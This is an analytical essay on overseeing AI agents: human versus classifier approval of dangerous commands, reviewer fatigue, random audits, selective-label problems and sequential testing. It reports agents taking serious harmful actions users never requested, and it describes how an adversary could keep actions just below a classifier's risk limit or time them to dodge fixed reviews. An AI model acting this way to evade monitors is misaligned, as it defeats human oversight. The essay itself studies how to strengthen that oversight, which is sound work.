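The right-hand column shows how much a person adds to the automated check. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six (5%) of them. If the errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

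If every reviewer caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, a company would need to require 16 approvals to match the classifier's 89% catch rate with people alone.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit or fatigue would explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the longer sessions may have differed in other ways.

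One reason for caution about the comparison is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that users could safely do without prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Finally, the experiment counted only false approvals, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% figure is hard to interpret without the matching rate of false refusals, which Anthropic doesn't give.

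Data from real users support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so differences between users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

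Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are probably safe, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and some of the rejected plans must reflect preferences about the work rather than danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few questions about a whole task than with hundreds about single commands.

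People also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A rule that requires human approval for everything can therefore lead to less review than a narrower one.

### Fatigue and effort

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for coding agents. Its simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of cases, called the reviewer's capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further case, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases would reach 20% at the 65th.

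Turan combined this with an automated guard's risk scores for 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending every action raised the share of dangerous actions that got through to 57%. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

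No real reviewers took part, and the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The assumed starting accuracy is also optimistic, because the model's reviewer begins perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in a session. The model contributes the idea that reviewers have limited attention, and that every routine case leaves less of it for a dangerous one.

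Turan also measured how much reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the reviewers were models, the figure doesn't measure how often human reviewers would agree. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If a company's reviewers differ this much in their tolerance for risk, the outcome will depend on who gets the case. Written criteria with worked examples would reduce this.

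Reviewers may also put in less effort when an AI has already given a confident opinion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw 30 statements, each with a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, of the chance that it was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

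Hiding the AI's estimate wasn't a good remedy. In a follow-up experiment, people without it spent about 8% more time on each statement, but their accuracy fell from 72.3% to 68.9%. People who saw the estimate put in less effort, but this only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence, and the estimate helped accuracy more than the extra work did.

Overall, people gave too much weight to their own evidence, rather than deferring too much to the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

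The most accurate arrangement, which was right 74.9% of the time, let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the cases where it put the chance of truth between 33% and 69%. Overall accuracy was almost as high, at 74.7%, when people judged those uncertain cases without seeing the AI's estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how these results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that was right about 86% of the time on its own. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

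The fact-checking experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad, but when approving an agent's actions, a false approval of a production deletion costs 4,000 times as much as a false refusal. An AI that is 99% sure a deletion is safe is confident by the experiment's standard, but the remaining 1% is an expected loss of $20,000. For serious actions, an overseer should consider the possible harm as well as the AI's confidence when deciding what people review.

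### Choosing reviewers and what they see

Reviewers should record a first judgment before they see anyone else's. This sealed judgment could include a vote, an estimate of the chance that the proposal is bad, and the main reason for the vote. Suppose that most shared errors come from copying, and that sealing cuts the share of proposals on which all three reviewers judge alike from 50% to 10%. Requiring three approvals would then let through 2.7% of bad proposals instead of 10.4%. Sealing wouldn't help with errors that reviewers make because they all read the same misleading document.

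An ordinary chain can't keep reviewers' votes fully secret from one another. If a proposal reaches the third reviewer only after two approvals, that reviewer knows how the first two voted. To avoid this, all three can review it at the same time, which adds little work when most proposals are good.

Once everyone has recorded a judgment, reviewers can share their evidence and change their minds. A lone refusal may rest on something the others missed, so only the reviewer who refused should withdraw it, and they should record what new evidence changed their mind. Keeping the first votes lets the overseer see how many final approvals came from persuasion.

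A reviewer could likewise commit to a view before seeing the AI's opinion. This might maintain the reviewer's effort without losing the AI's information. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this approach, and they warn that people might exaggerate their first answers if they knew the system would combine them with the AI's.

How the AI's opinion is presented can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny applications. Those who saw only whether the AI's risk score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself. But the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so anything that moved them toward its answer helped. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no difference between a full estimate and a simpler three-level signal in a setting where people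 did have information of their own. A bare yes or no also gives reviewers little to check, which is a drawback if their purpose is to catch what the AI missed.

Giving each reviewer different evidence reduces the errors that sealing can't, and may be worthwhile even if it makes each reviewer less accurate. Three specialists who each pass 30% of bad proposals, but make independent errors, would all approve only 2.7% of them. Three generalists who each pass 20%, but share a single judgment on half the proposals and judge the rest independently, would all approve 10.4%.

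The voting rule has to suit this division of work. Suppose a proposed deletion is bad because the backup is broken, and only the reviewer who tests the backup can find out. That reviewer catches 80% of such faults. The other two see nothing wrong and each approve 90% of the time, as they would for a good proposal. If two of three approvals are enough, 84.6% of these bad deletions pass, because the other two can outvote the reviewer who tested the backup. If all three must approve, 16.2% pass. A reviewer who is the only one to check something important therefore needs a veto.

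Combining people with automated checks is another way to get different errors, but Anthropic's results suggest that the combination doesn't guarantee them. People add little by glancing at the same command as the classifier, but they can gain evidence it lacks by reading the whole plan or phoning the owner of the data. A sensible division would have the automated check screen every command, while people review plans and the few actions that could do serious and irreversible harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

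Independence also matters when several reviewers are automated. Three copies of one classifier will mostly miss the same commands, so they count as roughly one reviewer. Different models may still share training data and blind spots, so an overseer should measure how often they fail on the same commands before treating their approvals as separate evidence.

Finally, each reviewer needs a daily limit on cases. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each request needs three approvals, and a reviewer may judge at most 20 requests a day. The company then needs 30 reviewers. If it has only ten, it can require one approval for every request, or three approvals for the 66 riskiest and automated checks for the rest.

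Asking the same ten people for all 600 judgments could be worse than asking them for fewer. At the rates in Anthropic's study, one reviewer early in a session catches about 17% of dangerous commands, while three reviewers who have each already seen 50 prompts would together catch about 14%, even if their errors were independent.

No study has established the right limit for serious proposals. A permission prompt takes seconds and a deployment review may take days, so 50 prompts can't be converted into an equivalent number of deployments. A company would have to find its own limit by tracking how reviewers' accuracy changes as their caseload grows.

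### The two-person rule in EU law

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each person must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

With the example reviewers above, requiring two approvals would let through 4% of false matches if their errors were independent, and 12% if the two judged alike half the time. The protection therefore depends on how independent the two reviews are. Article 14 says "separately", but it doesn't require the second person to use different evidence or to be unaware of the first person's conclusion, and two people comparing the same blurred photograph could easily make the same mistake.

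The two-person requirement also has a broad exception. It doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The rule isn't yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. Systems on the market before then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

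## What to leave to chance

An approval process can leave four things to chance: which cases get reviewed, who reviews them, when, and what the verdict is. Randomizing the first three only affects how a company uses its reviewers' attention, but a random verdict is much harder to justify because it decides whether the proposal goes ahead.

| What chance decides | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
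| Which cases get a review | A person checks a random 5% of an agent's edits | Estimating how often the agent errs, and discouraging bad acts, without checking everything |
| Who reviews | A draw sends each request to one of ten reviewers | Stopping proposers from choosing a lenient reviewer, and comparing reviewers fairly |
| When the review happens | Spot checks come at unannounced times | Finding problems that follow a schedule |
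| The verdict | The process lets through 2% of the reversible requests it would otherwise refuse | Learning what would have happened to refused requests |

Companies can also choose at random which users get a new model first, which lets them compare those users with everyone else.

Random timing is useful even when nobody is trying to evade review. If an agent runs a clean-up job every Sunday and reviewers take their sample every Wednesday, they will never see the job. *The Power of Noise*, a forum post about randomness in algorithms, makes the general point that some fixed plan is always best if we know how likely each situation is, but otherwise randomness can protect us from patterns we failed to anticipate.

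### Random verdicts

Suppose an overseer approves a single proposal with probability *q*. As before, *p* is the chance that the proposal is bad, *L* is the loss if a bad one goes ahead, and *d* is the cost of refusing a good one. The expected loss is

*q* × *pL* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)*d*

The expected loss is linear in *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. The overseer should always refuse if *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*d* and always approve if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every value of *q* gives the same expected loss, so randomizing gains nothing.

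For a production deletion that nobody has reviewed, approving loses $20,000 on average and refusing loses $495. Deciding by coin toss loses about $10,250. Even a 5% chance of approval loses about $1,470, three times as much as refusing.

*Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (Kasy, 2016) applies the same reasoning to experiments. The expected error of a random procedure is a weighted average of the errors of the fixed procedures it chooses among, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those errors. In one example, an experimenter wants to estimate the effect of a treatment on four subjects who score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on an earlier measure. Tossing a coin for each subject, and starting again if all four land in the same group, gives an average squared error of 3.2. Pairing subjects with similar scores and randomly choosing which of each pair to treat reduces it to 1.5. Putting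 0 and 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other, so that both groups have the same average score, reduces it to 1.0. A company that wants to compare two review procedures on only four deployments should likewise match the groups by risk instead of drawing lots.

Adding stages doesn't change the conclusion. *Sequential Selection with Expirations* (2024) cites a standard result that for any random policy in a Markov decision process (a model of decisions made in sequence), some fixed policy does equally well. The result assumes that the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities and that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the policy.

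Random verdicts are also easy to exploit if an agent may resubmit a refused request. If each attempt has a 50% chance of approval, the request has a 97% chance of passing within five attempts.

### Learning from repeated decisions

The straight-line argument covers only the loss from the current proposal. If similar proposals keep coming, approving one also shows how such proposals turn out, and that information can be worth a small expected loss.

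Thompson sampling is a simple way to use chance for this purpose. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials in which doctors want to treat patients well while learning which treatment is best, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the rule as choosing each action with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. A decision-maker therefore tries several actions when unsure which is best, and almost always takes the same one when nearly sure.

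Suppose an agent keeps asking to reorganise shared folders, a change that is easy to undo. A good change gains $100 and a bad one loses $400, so approving makes money on average if more than 80% of the changes are good. The overseer starts by treating every possible share of good changes as equally likely. After three of the first four changes turn out well, the overseer estimates the share at 67%, which is too low to justify approval, but there is still a 26% chance that the true share is above 80%.

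An overseer who follows the estimate will refuse every later request and so learn nothing more. If 95% of the changes are actually good, each refusal gives up $75 on average. Under Thompson sampling, the overseer has a 26% chance of approving the next request. That chance rises to 83% if the next ten approved changes all turn out well, and falls to 6% if four of the ten go wrong.

Thompson sampling can be dangerous when losses are very unequal, because it approves an action with the probability that approval is the better choice, however large the loss if it isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that approving an agent's deletions gains an average of $500 per deletion, and a 90% chance that it loses an average of $20,000. Thompson sampling would approve one deletion in ten, with an expected loss of about $18,000 per approval.

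Learning does not require chance either. An overseer could decide in advance to approve the next ten folder requests and then reconsider. Thompson sampling is convenient because it experiments less as evidence builds up, without anyone having to set a schedule, but *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* calls it a heuristic and notes that it was not derived from a standard principle of optimisation.

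### Why mistaken refusals persist

The overseer who refuses every folder request cannot learn whether those refusals were right, because a refused proposal has no outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names this difficulty after the labels, or recorded outcomes, used to train and test predictive models. In its example, a judge deciding on bail can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned.

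More data doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which we can read as a lender with two groups of applicants. Everyone in both groups would repay. The lender's model can either favour the smaller group, which makes up 10% of applicants, or treat both groups alike. If it starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group, it accepts only them, and they all repay. Retraining the model on those results makes the preference as strong as the model allows. The lender has a perfect record and grows more confident, while refusing the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

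*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that a fixed cut-off can stay wrong when people learn only from the cases it accepts. If the first cut-off refuses a group that it should have accepted, the rule that looks best on the resulting data can refuse the same group. A later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), reports simulated lending in which an initial cut-off at a credit score of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the lender collected. The 2019 paper recommends rules that give every kind of case some chance of acceptance.

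#### The price of one-sided feedback

Mathematicians study this problem under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the original puzzle, in which a worker in a packing plant learns to spot rotten apples by eye and can check a judgment only by tasting the apple. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as a modern example, since users often don't check the messages a filter has removed.

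They also describe a guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000. Suppose a learner who saw every outcome would make at most *A* wrong approvals and *R* wrong refusals before finding the right rule. With one-sided feedback over *T* cases, a learner who uses chance can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most

*A* + 2√(*TR*)

This comes from balancing wrong refusals against wrong approvals. If the learner releases each refused case with probability *r*, discovering each of the *R* errors takes 1/*r* wrong refusals on average, or *R*/*r* in all. The releases add at most *rT* wrong approvals. The total, *R*/*r* + *rT*, is smallest when *r* = √(*R*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TR*).

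If *A* and *R* are both 5, a learner who sees everything makes at most 10 mistakes. With one-sided feedback over 10,000 cases, the learner should release about 2.2% of refused cases, and the limit is about 450 mistakes, or 4.5% of all cases. Over 100 cases, the learner should release 22% of them after refusal, and the limit is 50 mistakes, no better than tossing a coin. Random release therefore works best for decisions that recur thousands of times.

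The formula assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that at least one of the rules the learner is considering is always right. Real approvals meet neither condition, so an overseer should use the formula for a rough idea of how many cases to release, then adjust for how serious each kind of mistake is.

Here too, fixed methods can replace chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner with one-sided feedback can learn, without randomness, any set of rules that a learner who sees every outcome can learn. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) finds that when cases are indistinguishable, the best policy is a cut-off that starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Most companies would do the reverse when introducing an AI agent, and this policy makes sense only if the company can tolerate the early failures.

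Valdrighi and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require releasing anyone. For each refused case, the decision-maker sets a lowest and a highest plausible chance of a good outcome, then chooses the model that does best if the unseen outcomes are as unfavourable as those limits allow. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as seeing every outcome. It depends on knowing something about the refused cases in advance. Without that knowledge, the limits are 0% and 100%, and the method is still valid but may stay far from the right answer.

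### Releasing refused cases at random

Suppose a company has refused 1,000 requests from an agent to reorganise folders. It picks 20 at random, allows them, and finds that 18 turn out well. It can then estimate that 90% of the refused requests would have turned out well, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%.

Given the gains and losses in the folder example, the company should approve such requests if more than 80% are good. The estimate is above 80%, but the interval includes 80%, so the company doesn't yet know that its rule is too strict. If it released 100 requests and 90 turned out well, the interval would be about 83% to 94%, which would justify changing the rule.

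The company must draw the 20 requests at random. If staff picked the ones that looked safest, the company could infer little about the other 980 from 18 good outcomes. Even a random sample gives only an average for the whole group, so the company should look at what the two failures had in common before it starts approving everything.

Releasing the 20 requests gains the company $1,000 overall (18 × $100 − 2 × $400). If the refusals had been right and only four requests had turned out well, the company would have lost $6,000 to confirm its rule. If the requests had been for production deletions instead of folder changes, two failures would have lost it $4 million.

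#### Learning from differences between reviewers

If companies assign cases to reviewers at random, they can learn how some refused cases would have turned out without releasing anything a reviewer has refused. Suppose a strict reviewer and a lenient one each receive 1,000 cases at random. The strict one approves 700, of which 14 go wrong. The lenient one approves 900, of which 34 go wrong. The two sets of cases are alike on average, so if the lenient reviewer would also approve everything the strict one would, the 200 extra approvals account for the 20 extra failures. About 90% of the cases that only the lenient reviewer would approve therefore turn out well.

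Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use this idea with bail judges in New York City, where cases are assigned almost at random. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the misconduct rate among the released is close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they estimate the rate by extrapolating the trend among the most lenient real judges. The algorithm they built this way had a 12.1% lower mean squared error than a conventional one. It also removed a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the average risk scores of Black and white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct.

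In the folder example, however, the comparison gives no direct evidence about the 100 cases that even the lenient reviewer refuses.

#### The ethics of releasing doubtful cases

When a company randomly approves a request it had refused, it knowingly takes a risk it has just judged too high. This is easiest to defend when the company itself bears the loss, and much harder when the harm would fall on customers who don't know about the experiment and gain nothing from it. The objection is strongest in cases like bail, where a defendant the court released only to collect data could commit a crime against someone.

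But refusing can also harm people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that in lending, the errors that show up in the data hurt the lender, while the hidden ones mostly hurt the applicants it turned away. Anyone who looks only at recorded failures will miss the harm to those applicants. A lender that never tests its refusals may turn away the same people for years without evidence that they would have defaulted.

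Whether random release is acceptable depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome is, who would suffer it, and whether there is a safer way to learn the same thing. An overseer of AI agents can often run the refused action on a copy of the data, which banks and courts can't do. If a deletion breaks the copy, the overseer learns that the refusal was right without any customer losing anything. Some effects can't be tested on a copy, such as how customers would react to a message.

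When only a real release can test a refusal, the company should choose among cases that it can reverse, cap the total loss, watch each case closely and tell the people who might be affected. It can also concentrate on requests that it only narrowly refused, since those have the smallest expected loss. With these limits, the company never tests its refusals of the most dangerous requests. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against ignoring any kind of case entirely, but when the harm would be irreversible, staying uncertain about a refusal is better than testing it.

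### Opponents who adapt

Someone who discovers a fixed rule can plan around it. Suppose a reviewer has time to check one of two daily batches of actions, and an attacker wants to slip one harmful action through. If the reviewer always checks the morning batch, the attacker can use the afternoon batch and never get caught. If the reviewer tosses a coin each day to choose a batch, the harmful action has a 50% chance of being reviewed whichever batch it is in, as long as the attacker can't see the result of the toss first.

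The straight-line argument doesn't apply here, because the attacker's choice depends on the reviewer's policy. Kasy allows for this in a footnote, suggesting a final coin toss to decide which group gets the treatment if the experimenter worries that someone has manipulated the data. Usually it is still better to randomise the review than the verdict. If an attacker has learned to keep each action just below a classifier's risk limit, a company could randomly refuse some of the actions just below the limit, but it would refuse many good ones too. If it randomly selected some for review instead, reviewers could tell the good actions from the bad.

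Sceptical audiences create a similar problem. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) agree with Kasy that an experimenter who cares only about their own expected results never strictly needs to randomise, but they also consider one who must satisfy people with different prior beliefs, such as a regulator. Any fixed design can miss the evidence that matters under one of those people's beliefs. With a large enough sample, a random design does nearly as well as possible under all of their beliefs. A fixed design is usually better when the sample is small and the experimenter cares mostly about their own judgment.

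In their model, the experimenter collects the evidence at random but chooses whichever option worked better. A company could do the same by letting an outside auditor draw cases for review at random while keeping its approval rule fixed. Such a sample can convince outsiders when an agent makes 1,000 edits a day, but a company that makes three deployments a year should review all of them.

### Random audits

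Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of an agent's actions after they happen and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see. Each bad action then has a 4% chance of being caught (0.05 × 0.8). If the agent makes 50 bad actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.96⁵⁰).

On average, 24 bad actions go undetected before the first detection. If each one loses $20, the total is $480, a reasonable price for learning that the agent is faulty, but at $2 million each the total is $48 million. Random audits therefore suit small, recurring harms and are almost useless against a single irreversible one, which they would miss 96% of the time. They can also come too late if an agent makes all 50 mistakes within a minute.

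Many companies would rather check the actions that look most suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes how insurers typically rank claims by their predicted chance of fraud and investigate those at the top. This catches more fraud of the kinds the insurer already knows about, but it is another case of one-sided feedback, because nobody investigates the claims the model rates as safe. The paper also defines a random version that favours suspicious claims but can select others too.

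A company could divide its reviews in a similar way. If it can check 50 of 1,000 daily actions, it might take the 30 with the highest risk scores and draw 20 at random from the other 970. Each randomly drawn action represents about 49 of the 970, so one bad action among the 20 suggests about 49 bad actions in that group. A single day's sample is far too small to rely on, since the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 9 to 230, but after 20 days the company will have drawn 400 actions at random.

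#### Evidence from Danish tax audits

Audits may also change behaviour, and the best evidence comes from taxation. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses a field experiment with more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Half were randomly selected for a thorough audit, and the rest were deliberately not audited. The next year, randomly selected people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

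Earlier audits and threatening letters made people report more of the income that only they could declare. Neither affected income that employers and other third parties reported directly to the tax authority, where evasion was already close to zero. Most income was reported this way, so overall evasion was modest.

This suggests that overseers of AI agents should use independent records first. If a cloud host keeps its own log of every deletion, an overseer can check the agent's account of each one instead of a sample. Random audits add most where the agent's report is the only evidence, such as its explanation of why it considered the deleted data obsolete.

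The deterrent effect is less certain to carry over to AI agents. Taxpayers have money to lose and remember last year's audit, while an agent may start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Audits could still influence agents if developers use the findings in training or withdraw permissions from agents that fail. Audits could also influence the companies that run agents, which face penalties much as taxpayers do.

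### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious use of random review, as the basis for decisions that no person sees. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a Future of Life Institute grant page, he describes it as a middle ground between leaving a system alone and having a human control each decision.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* gives the details. Each time the system needs human feedback, it does the following:

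1. It makes a random draw with a very small chance of consulting a person. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. It predicts what the person would eventually tell it if the draw led to a consultation.
3. It acts on that prediction, whatever the result of the draw.
4. If the draw did call for a consultation, the person receives the relevant background and gives an answer, possibly long after the decision. The system can learn from that answer.

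The main attraction is that one person can oversee a very large number of decisions. A thousand agents that each make 1,000 edits a day would produce about ten consultations a day. The person could spend an hour on each instead of a few seconds, so the system would be predicting a careful judgment. Christiano suggests that even a democratic vote could take the person's place, because the system doesn't have to wait for the answer before acting.

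He would keep consulting people because they need practice and because the system may need examples to learn from. A system that already understands people well might need very few examples. A weaker one may predict well only if it consults people regularly, although many similar systems could share the data.

The proposal depends on three demanding assumptions about prediction. The first is that the system can predict human judgments accurately, including in unusual cases. Christiano acknowledges that nothing guarantees this, but he expects good enough predictors by the time AI is broadly at human level, since the task never requires more than human ability. The second is that the predictor can't predict the outcome of the draw. If it could, its predictions for unsupervised decisions could differ from what people say when asked. The third is that the system follows its predictions. Christiano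 notes that every form of oversight requires the system to comply, and that this one adds the predictor as another point of failure.

Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the human's mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a system that predicted them accurately would do the same. Longer deliberation should help, but only if the people consulted take the time. Christiano proposes a partial check on the predictor by recording the background to a decision and testing whether an AI or a person better predicts the result of a long deliberation.

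To be 95% confident that the predictor is wrong less than 1% of the time, an overseer needs about 300 consultations in a row without a wrong prediction. At one consultation per 100,000 decisions, that takes 30 million decisions. The thousand agents would make that many in a month, but a single agent making 1,000 edits a day would need about 82 years.

For an agent that makes one production deletion a month, the first consultation would come after more than 8,000 years on average. The company could instead consult a person about every deletion, which would take little time at one deletion a month. The system must wait for the person's answer before an irreversible act, because an answer that comes after the records are gone can only improve later predictions.

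## Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

An overseer can collect results from test runs before approving an AI system, and from random checks on its work afterward. In both cases, the overseer must decide when there are enough results to act on. An overseer who stops at the first good result can easily become certain too early.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a company compares a new agent with an old one that is in fact equally good. If the company looks at the results once, a standard significance test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If it looks five times as results come in, and stops at the first significant difference, it will find one about 14% of the time. Half of these false findings favour the new agent, so the chance of wrongly preferring it rises from 2.5% to about 7%.

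Each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If each look has a 5% chance of a false finding, five looks at separate sets of data would produce at least one false finding 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The actual figure is lower because each look reuses the data from earlier ones.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. With ten looks the error rate is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*, and a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives 26.1% for an experimenter who tests after every observation. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" result eventually.

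The same thing happens in an approval process if a team fails a safety evaluation, reruns it on an unchanged system, and submits the first passing result.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every observation without inflating the error rates (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945). The test tracks the likelihood ratio in favour of the system being good, given the results so far.

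Suppose an overseer would accept an agent that fails in 1% of test runs but not one that fails in 5%. The overseer will tolerate a 5% chance of refusing the good agent and a 1% chance of approving the bad one. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Testing continues until the ratio reaches one of two limits:

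- Pass the agent at (1 − 0.05)/0.01 = 95.
- Refuse it at 0.05/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.051.

These limits follow from the error rates. Every series of results that ends in a pass is at least *A* times as probable from the good agent as from the bad one, where *A* is the passing limit. The good agent's total chance of passing is therefore at least *A* times the bad agent's. The overseer wants those chances to be 95% and 1%, so *A* can be at most 95. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

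An agent with no failures passes after 111 runs, because 1.042 to the power of 111 is just over 95. Each failure divides the ratio by five, which takes about 39 more clean runs to offset.

| Failures so far | Agent passes after this many runs in total | Agent is refused if the latest failure comes by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | n/a |
| 1 | 151 | never |
| 2 | 191 | 7 |
| 3 | 231 | 47 |
| 4 | 271 | 87 |

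A test with the number of runs fixed in advance would need at least 259 runs, with up to five failures allowed, to achieve the same error rates. Wald's formulas predict that the sequential test takes an average of 169 runs for the good agent and 70 for the bad one. These averages are approximate because the formulas assume that the ratio lands exactly on a limit, whereas a failure usually carries it well past the lower one. An exact calculation gives averages of 176 and 86 runs, a 2.9% chance of refusing the good agent instead of the intended 5%, and a 1.0% chance of approving the bad one.

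Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when choosing between two such possibilities. But an agent's true failure rate may fall between the two being tested. An agent that fails in 2.5% of runs takes about 245 runs on average and passes 44% of the time, so the overseer must choose the two failure rates carefully. The test also has no maximum length. An overseer can set one and refuse any agent that reaches it without passing, which causes more false refusals but no more false approvals.

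Saving runs matters when each one is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's success rate with a fixed sample takes about 100 runs per task. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, checking 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per change. In experiments with five models and three tasks, Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%. Those experiments cost only about three cents a run, so the tasks were probably much simpler than those in the cost estimate. Bhardwaj's tool can also return a verdict of "inconclusive", in which case an approval process should gather more evidence.

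### Planned looks

Reviewers who meet once a week can't decide after every run. Group-sequential tests, which are common in medicine, allow a fixed number of looks at the data at planned times. Each look uses a stricter threshold than a single test would, which keeps the overall error rate down.

Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and relaxes later. The table shows both for four equally spaced looks and an overall 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit. Each entry is the largest p-value that allows stopping. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if there were no real benefit. The O'Brien–Fleming figures come from *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025).

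| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0091 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 0.0091 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.0091 | 0.0097 |
| 4 | 0.0091 | 0.0215 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires the same total lead at every look. If a new agent must be ahead by 40 successes to pass at the end, it must also be ahead by 40 to pass after a quarter of the runs, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. The final threshold is close to the threshold for a single-look test, so adding early looks barely increases the number of runs needed. In an example from the same paper, a test that would need 50 subjects with one look needs at most 51.1.

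*From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) cites a review in which about 61% of published group-sequential trials used O'Brien–Fleming-type limits. The 2025 paper favors Pocock limits for animal experiments, where stopping early spares animals. O'Brien–Fleming limits are a better choice for an approval that is hard to reverse, because overseers should require overwhelming evidence to approve after only a few results. They could reasonably use a looser limit for halting an agent that seems dangerous.

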